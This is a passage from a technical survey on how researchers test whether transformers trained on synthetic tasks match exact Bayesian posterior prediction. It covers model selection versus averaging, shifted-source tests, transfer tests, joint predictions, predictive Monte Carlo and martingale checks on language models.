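When tasks come from several families, the Bayesian reference averages the families' predictions, weighted by posterior probability. An alternative is to pick the most suitable family and use only its prediction. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how a transformer could do this by splitting the context into a training part and a validation part, running K candidate methods on the training part, and keeping the one with the lowest validation error.

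Bai and colleagues apply the construction to regression in which the noise level is one of K values. The reference is a mixture of K ridge regressions whose weights depend on the context in a complicated way. Selecting a single penalty by validation is simpler, and they prove that its risk exceeds the Bayes risk by at most a constant times (log K / N)^(1/3), where N is the number of examples. By the squared-error identity, the same bound applies to the average squared distance between the two predictions. Selection is therefore provably close to the reference in long contexts, although halving the bound takes eight times as many examples.

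The tasks in their experiments had 20 weights, each with variance 1/20, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5. After 20 examples, a single transformer came close to the Bayes risk at both noise levels, which ridge regression with any one penalty couldn't do. This result rules out a fixed penalty but doesn't distinguish selection from averaging, because both adapt to the noise.

Averaging over noise levels and selecting one give different predictions when the context leaves the noise level in doubt. Suppose the correct ridge penalties for two possible noise levels are 0.2 and 5. In a direction with eigenvalue 1, these penalties keep 0.83 and 0.17 of the least-squares weight. If both noise levels are equally probable, averaging keeps 0.5, while selection keeps either 0.83 or 0.17.

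Panwar and colleagues reply to Bai and colleagues that a Bayesian average handles mixed tasks without a separate selection step. They add that, in theory, selection approaches the Bayes risk only in long prompts, whereas their transformers matched the exact mixture at every length. Their task with a first weight of 3 or −3 distinguishes the two explanations well. Before any examples, a network that picked one of the two families at random would have an expected squared error of 27, whereas the mixture, which the transformer matched, has an error of 18.

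Their model trained with unequal families is even more informative. Before any examples, its implied first weight was about 1. Selecting the more common family would have given 3, and averaging the two equally would have given 0.

This excludes strict selection on that task, but a softer version is harder to exclude. The construction by Bai and colleagues outputs a mixture of all candidates whose validation errors are within a small tolerance of the best, so it may also average when the evidence is weak. To distinguish it from the reference, a researcher needs contexts with intermediate evidence. If the examples make the first family three times as probable as the second, the correct implied weight is 1.5, and a mixture with any other proportions gives a different value. As the proportions approach the posterior probabilities, the selector converges to the reference.

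### Tuning, seeds and architectures

A researcher learns nothing from a rival algorithm that fails because its settings were badly chosen. Training adjusted millions of the network's weights to the training distribution, so the rival's step size, penalty and number of iterations should be tuned too. The strictest procedure is to tune these settings to match the network's predictions, then measure the distance between the two on fresh contexts. If even the best setting is far from the network, the researcher can exclude the whole family of settings. The Bayesian reference is not tuned, because the stated prior fixes everything in it.

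Good contexts separate the candidate algorithms even after tuning. In the regression example with eigenvalues 10 and 1, one gradient step with step size 0.0909 has a total squared difference from ridge regression of 0.335. The best step size for that context, 0.098, reduces the difference only to 0.329, because a single step size can't fit both directions.

Several training runs are necessary because the network's distance from the reference varies with the random seed. For example, Feder and Urbanke trained two four-layer networks, differing only in their seeds, on the hidden-pair problem. A rival algorithm with a gap to Bayes of 0.05 bits would have been closer to the reference than one network and further from it than the other.

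Training a different architecture of similar size on the same data shows whether the test is demanding. If a network that can't perform the computation comes equally close to the reference, closeness on that test is weak evidence for the computation. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM in the same way as their transformer. The LSTM's error was much higher, about the same as after only five steps of Newton's iteration.

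Although the LSTM and five Newton iterations had equal average errors, their predictions differed. Fu and colleagues queried each method on examples it had already seen. The LSTM was more accurate on recent examples than on old ones, as is gradient descent that processes one example at a time, whereas five Newton iterations were equally accurate on both.

### A prior chosen to keep the candidates apart

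Researchers can also build the separation into the training prior. *Universal priors* does so for an empirical Bayes problem. Each context is a list of n counts, each drawn from a Poisson distribution with its own hidden mean. The hidden means come from an unknown distribution G. The network has to estimate all n means, and it can do better than treating each count separately because the counts together are evidence about G.

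The researchers restricted G to a list of 2, 5 or 10 distributions so that they could compute the exact reference as a finite sum. Most random lists would make a poor test. If the distributions on a list are easy to tell apart, a long context identifies G almost with certainty, and the reference gives the same answers as an oracle that knows G. A network whose predictions are close to the reference would then also be close to the oracle.

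To avoid this, the researchers drew 2,000 random lists of each size and kept the one that most separated the reference from the oracle, as measured by the reference's average regret. Regret here equals the average squared distance between the two sets of estimates. They then trained a transformer on that list alone. For all three list sizes, the transformer's squared distance from the reference was far smaller than the regret, as the separation rule requires.

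A selector, which picks the most probable G and ignores the rest, is a more realistic rival than the oracle, which no network could imitate without knowing G. The selector can also be much closer to the reference. Suppose two distributions give estimates that differ by δ, and the likelier one has posterior probability p. The oracle's expected squared distance from the reference is p(1 − p)δ², while the selector's squared distance is (1 − p)²δ². These are equal at even odds, but at odds of 9 to 1 the selector's squared distance is one ninth of the oracle's. The published comparison would be stronger if it included the selector.

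In a further experiment, the researchers gave the network contexts longer than those in training and compared its estimates with a range of *tempered* posteriors, in which the likelihood is raised to a power α before it multiplies the prior. The exact posterior has α = 1, and smaller values give the data less weight. The network's estimates were closest to the posterior with α equal to about the training length divided by the test length. The match was very close for two distributions, and the pattern held, with more scatter, for five and ten.

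This happens because the network has no position information and its attention layers average over the context, so its output depends on the proportions of the different counts and not on how many counts the context contains. A coin predictor with the same limitation, trained on contexts of 32 tosses, would answer 6/34 = 0.176 after 5 ones in 32 and again after 10 ones in 64. The exact answer for the longer context is 11/66 = 0.167. With α = ½, the likelihood θ¹⁰(1 − θ)⁵⁴ becomes θ⁵(1 − θ)²⁷, and the tempered posterior also gives 0.176. At the training length, α is 1 and the tempered rule matches the exact posterior on every context, so only the longer contexts could distinguish them.

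## Predicting how the network behaves under changed conditions

On tasks from the training prior, the reference's prediction is the best possible one, so any sufficiently accurate predictor will agree with it. A harder test is to keep the network's weights fixed and change the source of the data without signalling the change. Before running the network, the researcher calculates what the reference would predict if it kept using the training prior. The reference now makes errors that follow from that prior, and accuracy alone would not lead another predictor to make the same errors.

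The coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8 illustrate this error. The reference's odds in favour of 0.8 are 4 to the power of the number of ones minus the number of zeros. Suppose the bias is 0.2 for 128 tosses and then switches to 0.8. At the switch, zeros outnumber ones by about 77, and this gap then shrinks by only 0.6 per toss on average. The reference therefore keeps predicting 0.2 for roughly another 128 tosses, with an expected excess log loss of 1.2 bits per toss. A predictor that used only the last 20 tosses would recover within about 20 tosses.

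The training prior and the changed source completely determine the forecast, so a match with the network's behavior can't come from fitting, as it can when a researcher picks the prior after seeing the results. The match is still weak evidence if other plausible predictors would give the same number, so the researcher also has to check which of them would pass each test.

### Sources with shared structure

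In October 2026, Feder and Urbanke reported four such tests of small transformers. Two change the source, and the other two stay within the training family but focus on predictions where rivals should differ.

The sources other than the coins are Markov chains with new transition probabilities for every sequence. Each row of probabilities is the product, entry by entry, of L random rows from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, rescaled to sum to 1, where L is called the *depth*. At depth 0 all symbols are equally likely, and greater depths concentrate the probability on fewer symbols.

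In the *product source*, each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of numbers from 1 to 8. The two numbers follow separate Markov chains, so a predictor given the code must learn 112 free probabilities instead of 4,032. The hidden-pair problem described earlier is a smaller version in which the code changes from sequence to sequence. In the *shared-base source*, all 64 rows are distortions of one hidden list of symbol frequencies, so transitions out of one symbol are evidence about what follows the others. The *uniform-base source* is a control that replaces the hidden list with equal frequencies, and its rows share only their depth.

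The tests would mean little if the networks had not learned these structures. With a fixed code, a two-layer network's gap from the reference was as large as 0.124 bits after 32 symbols but less than 0.009 bits after 1,024. With a hidden code, two-layer networks stayed far from the reference, while eight-layer networks with more training came close. Four times as many training sequences reduced the small network's gap only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits in one run, while doubling the data for an eight-layer network reduced its gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits. On the shared-base source, eight-layer networks stayed within 0.007 bits of the reference for the first 64 symbols, where two-layer networks had gaps of up to 0.22 bits.

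### Shuffled labels

For the first test, Feder and Urbanke took the network trained on the fixed code and shuffled the 64 labels of each test source, keeping the shuffle the same throughout a sequence. The sequence is as predictable as before. But the pairs (U, V) that the training code assigns to the labels no longer have independent coordinates, and the reference can only fit two separate chains. With enough data its regret approaches

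R = H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

where H is the entropy of the next values U′ and V′ given the current ones. In a source with four labels, for instance, let the first coordinate alternate between 0 and 1 and the second be a fair coin. Each step then has 1 bit of real uncertainty. Now relabel each pair so that the first number is the coin and the second records whether the original coordinates differ. Each new number looks like a fair coin when considered alone, so the reference loses 2 bits per step, 1 more than necessary, however long the sequence is.

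At depth 4, the formula predicts a regret of 2.237 bits, and the network's regret after 1,024 symbols was 2.309 bits. Most of the difference comes from the finite context, because the formula gives the limit for an infinite sequence. On the same sequences, the reference had a regret of 2.299 bits, 0.010 less than the network's. Two four-layer networks were closer to the reference, at 2.300 and 2.305 bits.

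The loss is a poor test at depth 1, although the result there looks even better, with 1.039 bits for the reference and 1.040 for the network. The true uncertainty is 4.955 bits per symbol, so a predictor that gave all 64 labels equal probability would have a regret of only 1.045 bits and would seem to pass. At depth 4 the same predictor would have a regret of 2.89 bits. The KL divergence from the reference's predictions to the network's is better evidence at depth 1, and it was below 0.005 bits after 1,024 symbols.

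Even at depth 4, a predictor that counted transitions separately for each coordinate, with any reasonable smoothing, would approach the same limit. The test is evidence against the network learning transitions between whole labels, because its regret would then eventually fall to zero. Agreement was also much weaker early on. After 32 symbols, the two-layer network's regret was 0.209 bits above the reference's at depth 4 and 0.320 bits above it at depth 1. With four layers, these gaps were about 0.06 and 0.09 bits.

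### Replaced transition matrices

In the second test, Feder and Urbanke kept the product source's code but replaced the transition matrix of one or both coordinates after 256 symbols. The reference treats the two coordinates separately, so its prediction is a product over coordinates, as is the true distribution, and the KL divergence between them is a sum of one term per coordinate. Since the coordinates have identical priors, replacing both matrices must add exactly twice as much expected regret as replacing one.

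| Source at depth 4, after 1,024 symbols | Reference regret (bits) | Network regret (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.062 | 0.066 |
| One new matrix | 0.236 | 0.239 |
| Two new matrices | 0.417 | 0.416 |

The published comparison is between a predicted extra regret of 0.345 bits for two new matrices and a measured value of 0.350 bits. The prediction is twice the network's own extra regret for one new matrix, so it is not based on the prior alone. The reference's extra regret for two new matrices was 0.355 bits on these sequences.

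Doubling would also occur in any other predictor that treats the two coordinates separately and symmetrically, such as one that used only the latest 100 symbols or one that predicted raw frequencies for each coordinate. The doubling therefore shows only that the network keeps the coordinates separate.

The regret itself, 0.416 bits against 0.417, is more informative. The reference assumes that the source never changes, so it keeps using the 256 symbols from the old matrices. If it had restarted at the change, its regret would have been about 0.1 bits by the end. The network adapted as slowly as the reference, which rules out predictors that discard old data but not simple counting over the whole context with slightly different smoothing.

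### A symbol that appears for the first time

When a symbol first appears, the context contains no record of what follows it. On the shared-base source, the reference can still use transitions out of other symbols to estimate the hidden frequencies. On the uniform-base source, those transitions give no information about what follows the new symbol, and the reference gives every possible next symbol a probability of 1/64.

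Feder and Urbanke measured how much each predictor improved on equal probabilities at such moments. On the shared-base source at depth 1, after 64 symbols, the reference gained 0.799 bits and an eight-layer network gained 0.793. A network trained on the uniform-base source gave almost exactly equal probabilities and lost at most about 0.0005 bits.

The obvious alternative predictor counts how often each symbol has occurred and adds ½ to each count. On the shared-base source, it was only 0.05 bits worse than the reference at depth 1, but 0.211 ± 0.049 bits worse at depth 8, where the network was 0.012 ± 0.011 bits worse. On the uniform-base source, counting was 0.07 to 0.41 bits worse. This test therefore rules out plain counting, though the depth-1 result alone would hardly have done so. A predictor that picked the single most probable list of frequencies, instead of averaging over all of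 them, might still pass. Feder and Urbanke did not score such a predictor, and with only about 60 eligible sequences at each depth after 64 symbols, a small difference would be hard to detect.

### When copying starts to pay

When a symbol recurs, a predictor can copy by raising the probability of whatever followed that symbol before. At depth 0 in the shared-base source, all rows are the same, so the order of the symbols carries no information and copying can only hurt. The reference isn't given the depth, so it still copies a little, which makes its predictions worse. Copying helps at greater depths.

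To measure how much the order of the symbols helps prediction, Feder and Urbanke compared the reference with a second Bayesian predictor that uses only symbol frequencies. To make the same comparison for the network, they trained a twin on the same sequences with the order shuffled, so that it could learn frequencies but not copying. The difference between the two networks' losses on ordered sequences measures how much the order improves the network's predictions.

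| Depth | Reference's gain from order after 32 symbols (bits) | Network's gain, two runs (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.031 | −0.067, −0.061 |
| 2 | 0.062 | 0.055, 0.057 |
| 3 | 0.183 | 0.184, 0.181 |

At depth 3, the network also matched the reference after 64 symbols (0.263 bits versus 0.262). At depth 0, the network's loss had the predicted sign but was about twice the predicted size, with standard errors below 0.01.

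Any predictor that mixes symbol frequencies with a moderate amount of copying will lose at depth 0 and gain at depth 3, so the signs are easy to reproduce. The sizes are harder to match, because a single predictor has to get the right gain at several depths without being given the depth. The networks matched the sizes at depths 2 and 3 but not at depth 0.

### The transfer test in human perception

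Researchers who study human perception faced the same problem earlier. People often come close to the Bayesian optimum when they combine what they see with what they expect. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argued that near-optimal performance is necessary for calling perception Bayesian but is weak evidence for it, since a process that hardly resembles Bayes' rule can also perform almost optimally. For example, a person could learn a look-up table by trial and error, with a separate response for each combination of prior and noise level, without representing either.

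One proposed way to distinguish a Bayesian observer from a look-up table is a *transfer test*. A person learns the components separately, such as a prior in one task and a noise level or reward system in another, and then faces a new combination of them. A Bayesian observer should combine them correctly at once, while a look-up table needs new feedback.

Maloney and Zhang (2010), in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, describe a successful case. Hudson and colleagues trained people to reach for a target in a prescribed time. They then showed them rewards and penalties that depended on arrival time, and people chose nearly optimal times with no obvious sign of gradual learning. A simulated trial-and-error learner reached similar average times but did not reproduce the rest of the data.

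Other results are less favourable. In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020) asked people to find a hidden target from eight scattered dots. The target came from one of two priors, which participants could learn from feedback. After three blocks of trials, the researchers introduced a new, wider scatter. For the broader prior, the correct weight on the dots' average position is 0.85 at the familiar medium scatter and 0.58 at the new one. Participants did not reduce the weight significantly. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that the priors differed in width, and the weight fell but remained well above the optimum.

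A failure like this could mean that people combine the components badly or that they have learned the wrong prior. Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, separated these explanations by estimating each person's own prior and noise level and calculating how much their weight should change. A score of 0 means no transfer and 1 means the full calculated change. Participants averaged 0.59 if they had learned two priors one after the other and 0.46 if they had learned them together, a difference that could be due to chance. People did better with a new noise level between two familiar ones than with one outside the familiar range.

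A network can reach low training loss and still fail the transfer test. Suppose its training data include two priors and two noise levels, all visibly marked, but omit one of the four combinations. The omitted combination has probability zero under the training prior, so the network's answers to it don't affect the training loss. A correct answer would be evidence that the network handles prior and noise as separate components. A wrong answer would still be consistent with the network matching the posterior wherever training data exist.

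### Tasks outside the prior

In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) used the exact posterior to explain predictions that look surprising at first. They trained prior-data fitted networks on finite lists of functions, so they could compute the exact posterior prediction as a sum. A network trained only on functions with a single abrupt step made smooth predictions, because the posterior averages over many possible positions of the step. Another network, trained only on sine waves of one frequency, predicted a nearly flat line when given data from a wave of a different frequency. The exact posterior prediction was also nearly flat, because the posterior was spread over waves with different shifts. A third network, trained on sine waves and straight lines but never on a sum of the two, still predicted a gently sloping wave. The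 evidence consists mainly of plots of mean predictions.

The study also describes where the posterior is a poor guide. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to coins with a bias of 0.3 or 0.6, but the actual coin is fair. Before any tosses, the reference predicts 0.45, for a loss of only 0.007 bits. Each pair of one head and one tail then multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.24/0.21. After 50 such pairs, the odds are about 800 to 1 and the prediction is almost 0.6, so the additional data have increased the loss to 0.029 bits.

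It also doesn't help if a mixture of tasks in the prior would fit the data. Müller and colleagues tested a function that steps up and then down. An equal mixture of one upward and one downward step has the right mean, but each step alone fits part of the data very badly, so both get little posterior weight.

*A Research Question* points out that training does not settle what a network will do in such cases. Its example is a prior over two coin biases, 1/3 and 2/3, tested on a coin with a bias of 1/2. The posterior odds are 2 raised to the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. That difference is typically about 10 after 100 tosses, so the reference is usually confident in one of two wrong answers. Long sequences with balanced counts are very rare in training, so a network could reproduce the reference's error, do better by predicting 1/2, or produce nonsense, with almost no effect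 on its training loss.

Feder and Urbanke's coin networks show that a network can closely match the reference in training and still diverge from it under changed conditions. On its training distribution, the network trained on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 was within 0.00001 bits of the reference. On coins with a bias of 0.4, its regret after 256 tosses was 0.130 bits, compared with 0.151 for the reference. When the bias switched from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses, the network stayed wrong for a long time, as predicted, but its regret was 0.174 bits lower than the reference's at toss 228 and 0.03 bits higher at toss 256. The network trained on uniformly distributed biases stayed within 0.009 bits of its own reference throughout the same tests.

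A likely reason is that the two networks were trained on different distributions of counts. Under the uniform prior, every count of ones is equally common. Under the two-coin prior, a tie after 128 tosses has a probability of about 3 in 100 trillion, so 1.28 million training sequences would almost certainly contain none. The reference's prediction jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 near a tie, and the network trained on the two-coin prior had no examples of where to place the jump.

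If a context has probability zero under the prior, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, so there is no exact posterior against which to measure the network's error. Müller and colleagues trained 100 small networks to classify the inputs 0 and 1, then queried them on values in between. The answers varied with the random seed. Adding a little noise to the training inputs gave the intermediate values positive probability, and the networks' answers became much more consistent.

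The boundary between impossible and merely improbable contexts is not sharp. As Müller and colleagues made the data less likely under a prior of step functions, their network's predictions moved gradually from the posterior towards copying the nearest examples. A network can also fail on ordinary contexts if its architecture can't represent the answer. The predictions of their coin network depended only on the proportion of heads, so they were the same after one head as after many heads with no tails.

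A mismatch under changed conditions can mean that the network never learned the Bayesian rule, that it learned the rule only for probable contexts, or that its architecture can't implement the rule. The size of the error doesn't show which explanation is right. With enough data from a sloping wave, the exact posterior of Müller and colleagues settled on a function without the slope, while their network stopped matching the posterior and continued to predict the sloping wave, which made it more accurate.

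Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by reporting how probable each test context is under the training prior and by increasing the change in small steps to see where the network stops matching the exact posterior. Sometimes they can also predict how it will deviate. *Universal priors* does this for long contexts, deriving the tempered posteriors of the previous section from an explicit model of how the network handles the extra length.

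## What predictions leave undetermined about the posterior

The tests so far compare predictions, but two very different posteriors can lead to the same prediction. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other is a trick coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Both coins have a 1/2 probability of heads on the next toss, so a network that treated one as the other would still match the reference exactly. But the probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/2 for the trick coin.

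The difference appears after one more toss. If it lands heads, the correct probability of another head is still 1/2 for the fair coin but 1 for the trick coin. A network that matches the reference after every possible context also matches the reference's joint predictions, which for coins determine the prior. The ambiguity remains when a test checks one context but not its continuations.

In regression, two posteriors can give the same mean for the next output but otherwise differ. Aswadi and colleagues consider two weights and a single example with input (1, 1) and output 1, so the weights must add up to about 1. Under a normal prior, the posterior has a single peak at (0.5, 0.5). A *spike-and-slab* prior gives each weight a substantial chance of being exactly zero and otherwise draws it from a broad distribution. If only one weight is non-zero, the weights must be close to (1, 0) or (0,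 1), but the posterior mean is still (0.5, 0.5). For a new input of (1, −1), both posteriors give a mean output of 0, but the most likely outputs are near 0 under the normal prior, while the distribution has two peaks under the spike-and-slab prior.

### What each loss identifies

The table shows what a perfect score at a single context determines.

| Loss | Coin with bias θ | Linear regression |
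|---|---|---|
| Squared error on the next outcome | Posterior mean of θ | Mean output at the chosen input |
| Log loss on the next outcome | Posterior mean of θ | Full distribution of the output at that input |
| Joint log loss on k outcomes | Posterior averages of θ, θ², …, θᵏ | Joint distribution of the outputs at k inputs |

For a coin, predicting one toss determines only the posterior mean, under either log loss or squared error. Predicting two tosses jointly also determines the posterior variance, which is the probability of two heads minus the square of the probability of heads on one toss. This is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 for the fair coin and 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 for the trick coin. Under the uniform prior, after 5 heads in 32 tosses, the probability that the next two tosses are both heads is 0.0353 and the square of the one-toss probability is 0.0311, so the posterior variance is 0.0042.

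In linear regression with known noise, log loss on single outputs can reveal more about the posterior. The exact distribution of the output at every input would determine the whole posterior over the weights, because a researcher could remove the noise mathematically and reconstruct the weights' joint distribution. This reconstruction greatly magnifies small errors, so output distributions that are only approximately correct determine much less about the posterior.

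*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband et al., 2021) shows that, under some technical conditions, the joint KL divergence approaches the divergence between the two posteriors as the number of predicted outcomes grows. It also shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the predicted outcomes, acting on an approximate joint prediction lowers expected reward by at most √(2 KL), where KL is the joint KL divergence. However, *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) proves that a predictor can have a small log loss on single outcomes and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing. For example, someone who wants as many heads as possible should toss the trick coin first, keep it if it lands heads and otherwise switch to the fair coin, but they couldn't work this out from the single-toss probabilities alone.

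### Testing joint predictions

*The Neural Testbed* compares seven methods on classification problems generated by random neural networks. Each method learns from a training set and then predicts either one new label or ten labels jointly. Osband and colleagues measured each method's KL divergence from a predictor that knows the generating network, so their figures are a form of regret. The methods scored between 0.122 and 0.130 on single labels and between 0.947 and 1.375 on ten. The best method, a slow sampler over network weights, was 5% better than an ordinary network on single labels and 31% better on ten.

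A joint test can also fail to separate good predictors from bad ones if it uses the wrong inputs. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bag of coins that each have their own unknown bias. If the bag holds 1,000 coins and each of ten tosses uses a randomly chosen coin, the chance that any coin is tossed more than once is only about 4%, so a predictor that treats all tosses as independent scores almost as well as the exact one. Tossing a single coin ten times also fails, because a predictor that wrongly assumes all the coins share one bias gets a perfect score.

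Their remedy is to choose two inputs at random and draw all the test inputs from those two. They tried it on logistic regression, which predicts a binary label from a weighted sum of features. With five or more features, ten labels at two repeated inputs separated the exact predictor from a constant guess of 1/2 by a factor of two, while even 10,000 labels at random inputs did not.

### Predictive Monte Carlo

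Some networks output posterior draws directly, as an earlier section described. *Predictive Monte Carlo* obtains them from a network that only predicts. The network continues a context with random draws from its own predictions, much as a language model continues a text, and the researcher estimates the task from the completed sequence. Aswadi and colleagues applied it to their coin transformer as follows:

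1. Give the network a context, such as 32 tosses with 5 ones, and record its probability that the next toss is a one.
2. Draw a random toss with that probability and add it to the context.
3. Repeat until the continuation has 450 tosses.
4. Calculate the share of ones among all 482 tosses and record it as one draw of the bias.
5. Return to the original 32 tosses and repeat the procedure, 1,000 times in all.

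Starting from an empty context gives draws from the network's implicit prior instead.

For the exact reference predictor, the procedure works like an urn that starts with 6 red balls and 28 black ones. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Early draws therefore influence later ones, and the share of red in the urn settles at a different value in each run. Across runs, these values follow the Beta(6, 28) distribution, which is the posterior. Stopping each run after 450 tosses makes little difference, since the standard deviation would be 0.062 instead of 0.064. The transformer's samples closely followed the exact posterior, as did its samples from an empty context with the uniform prior.

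The method magnifies systematic errors. Suppose a network overstates the probability of a one by 0.01 at every step. After 5 ones in 32 tosses, this error adds only about 0.0005 bits to the expected loss on the next prediction. But the extra ones it samples raise all later predictions, so after 450 tosses the average estimate is about 0.027 too high, or roughly 40% of the posterior standard deviation.

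### Urns, regression and Markov chains

Aswadi and colleagues also tested urns with 12 outcomes, regression with eight weights and Markov chains with ten states. Each network trained on a finite list of tasks, so there are again two references, one for the list and one for the wider distribution behind it. The main measure of the difference between the recovered draws and each reference was the squared *energy distance*:

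2E‖U − V‖ − E‖U − U′‖ − E‖V − V′‖

Here U and U′ are independent draws from one distribution, and V and V′ are independent draws from the other. The result is zero only if the distributions are identical. For the fair coin and the trick coin, U is always 0.5 and V is either 0 or 1. The result is 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, although the prediction for the next toss is the same for both coins.

With lists of four or eight tasks, the recovered priors matched the list, and the recovered posteriors matched the list's posterior on contexts from familiar tasks. As the lists grew longer, the posteriors moved towards the reference for the wider distribution, as the networks' predictions had in earlier studies. On the urns, the energy distance showed this change, but the predictions on the same 16-draw contexts did not. Aswadi and colleagues explain that the network stays closer to the list's predictions early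 in a sequence. The continuations run to 255 draws, so the recovered posterior also reflects how the network predicts much later.

The match was looser for Markov chains. The researchers suggest that 90 free probabilities are hard to recover and that the network was small for the task. They also note that their reference ignores the evidence in the first symbol. Their estimation method probably contributes too. A continuation of 400 symbols visits each state only about 40 times, and the method adds one to the count for each of the ten possible transitions. This would pull the estimates about a fifth of the way towards equal probabilities, even for a perfect network.

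In regression, when a network trained on eight tasks was given a context from an unfamiliar task, the recovered posterior matched neither reference. The network may follow a different posterior there, or its predictions may not correspond to any posterior, in which case the estimates from its continuations are not posterior draws. Aswadi and colleagues say they don't know which explanation is right.

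### Exchangeability and the martingale property

Predictive Monte Carlo works only if the continuations behave like data from a fixed but unknown task. For coins, urns and regression, de Finetti's theorem guarantees this if the sequences the network generates are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the observations never changes the probability of a sequence. The training data are exchangeable, but a network trained on them may generate sequences that are not. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) likewise notes that, for transformers in general, the theorem applies only if the transformer's own distribution over sequences is exchangeable. For Markov chains, the conditions are that the probability of a sequence depends only on its first symbol and its transition counts, and that every state keeps recurring.

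The *martingale property* is a weaker condition. It requires that observations drawn from the network's own predictions leave its next prediction unchanged on average. After 5 ones in 32 tosses, the reference prediction is 6/34. Another one would raise it to 7/35, and a zero would lower it to 6/35. The average is

(6/34) × (7/35) + (28/34) × (6/35) = 6/34

Any Bayesian predictor for exchangeable data has this property. Since order doesn't matter, tosses 33 and 34 must have the same probability of being a one, given the first 32. The probability for toss 34 is the average of the predictions that would follow each possible outcome of toss 33, so that average must equal the prediction for toss 33.

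A violation rules out exact Bayesian prediction under every prior that treats the data as exchangeable, but not Bayesian prediction in general. For example, in the two-state hidden Markov model described earlier, after a single 1, the exact probability of another 1 is 0.644 for the next symbol and 0.615 for the symbol after that, because the hidden state may change.

A network can pass the test without matching the reference for any particular prior. The predictors for a uniform prior and a Beta(5, 5) prior both have the martingale property, and so does one that predicts the observed frequency of ones. A predictor can pass even if the order of the tosses affects its predictions. For example, if a predictor moves its prediction 10% of the way towards each new toss, the average prediction stays the same, but recent tosses count for more than old ones. In the long run, its continuations settle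 on all ones or all zeros, so predictive Monte Carlo would always recover a two-headed or two-tailed coin.

Statisticians have found weaker conditions under which predictive Monte Carlo still works. One is that the average drift in the predictions has a finite sum over an infinite continuation. This is difficult to check on a trained network. Aswadi and colleagues did not check it for their own networks, and they report that tests on TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network for tables, needed so many samples that the results were inconclusive. Without such a check, the best evidence that the method works is a match between the recovered draws and a known posterior.

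### The martingale test on language models

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) used the martingale property to test language models whose priors are unknown. The models were two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In the main experiments, the prompt stated that the data were independent draws from one distribution and listed 20, 50 or 100 of them. Each model then continued the list 200 times. The data were coin tosses with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, or normally distributed numbers with a standard deviation of 1. A further experiment used records of a symptom and a diagnosis for fictional patients.

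One statistic was the difference between the averages of the first and second halves of each continuation, which should be zero on average. Falck and colleagues used another to test whether an observation was more closely related to the next one than to later ones. They compared both statistics with the range containing 95% of the results from a reference Bayesian predictor.

| Data | Continuation length relative to context | Result |
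|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | Half | Most models within the range; GPT-4 outside it for biases of 0.3 and 0.5 |
| Coin tosses | Twice | More frequent deviations |
| Coin tosses, without the GPT models | Ten times | Larger deviations, with a steady drift towards ones |
| Numbers with mean −1 | Half | All models except GPT-3.5 clearly outside the range |
| Numbers with mean 0 | Half | Models often within the range |
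| Patient records | Half | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 outside the range |

The failures on long continuations are the least surprising. If a model makes a mistake at 1% of steps, 63% of 100-step continuations will contain at least one. Falck and colleagues therefore discarded outlying continuations and put more weight on shorter ones. The failures on numbers with mean −1 are stronger evidence, because they occurred in short continuations. GPT-3.5 was the exception there, but it failed in another way, because its numbers had a variance of 0.71. A Bayesian predictor that accepted the stated variance of 1 would produce a variance of at least 1, whatever its prior for the mean.

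Another test measured how quickly the spread of the estimates from the continuations shrank as the context grew. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 than for the Bayesian reference, although GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few tosses. A strong prior near the true bias could explain the overconfidence, but it should also have kept the spread small in longer contexts.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests for coin tosses over short horizons, where most models passed the checks. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 model on 10,000 sequences of coin tosses improved its results, but it still failed some checks.

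### Later tests and a reply

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered the same question repeatedly with its previous answers in the context, and the researchers recorded its exact probability for each option. The average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then stabilised. Starting with five answers that the model had given independently greatly reduced the drift, and fine-tuning also reduced it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. A model that repeated the proportions of its previous answers would also have stable averages.

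*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same principle to reasoning by testing whether a model's initial belief predicts how that belief will change. If the martingale property holds, regressing the change on the initial belief gives a slope of zero.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that such failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction but ask how much accuracy is lost. They prove that a model's KL divergence from the reference, averaged over orders of the same examples, equals the divergence of the order-averaged prediction plus the extra divergence from using a single order. Suppose the correct prediction is 0.5 and two orders of the same examples give 0.4 and 0.6. Each prediction has a divergence of 0.029 bits, but their average is exactly right, so all of the divergence comes from sensitivity to order.

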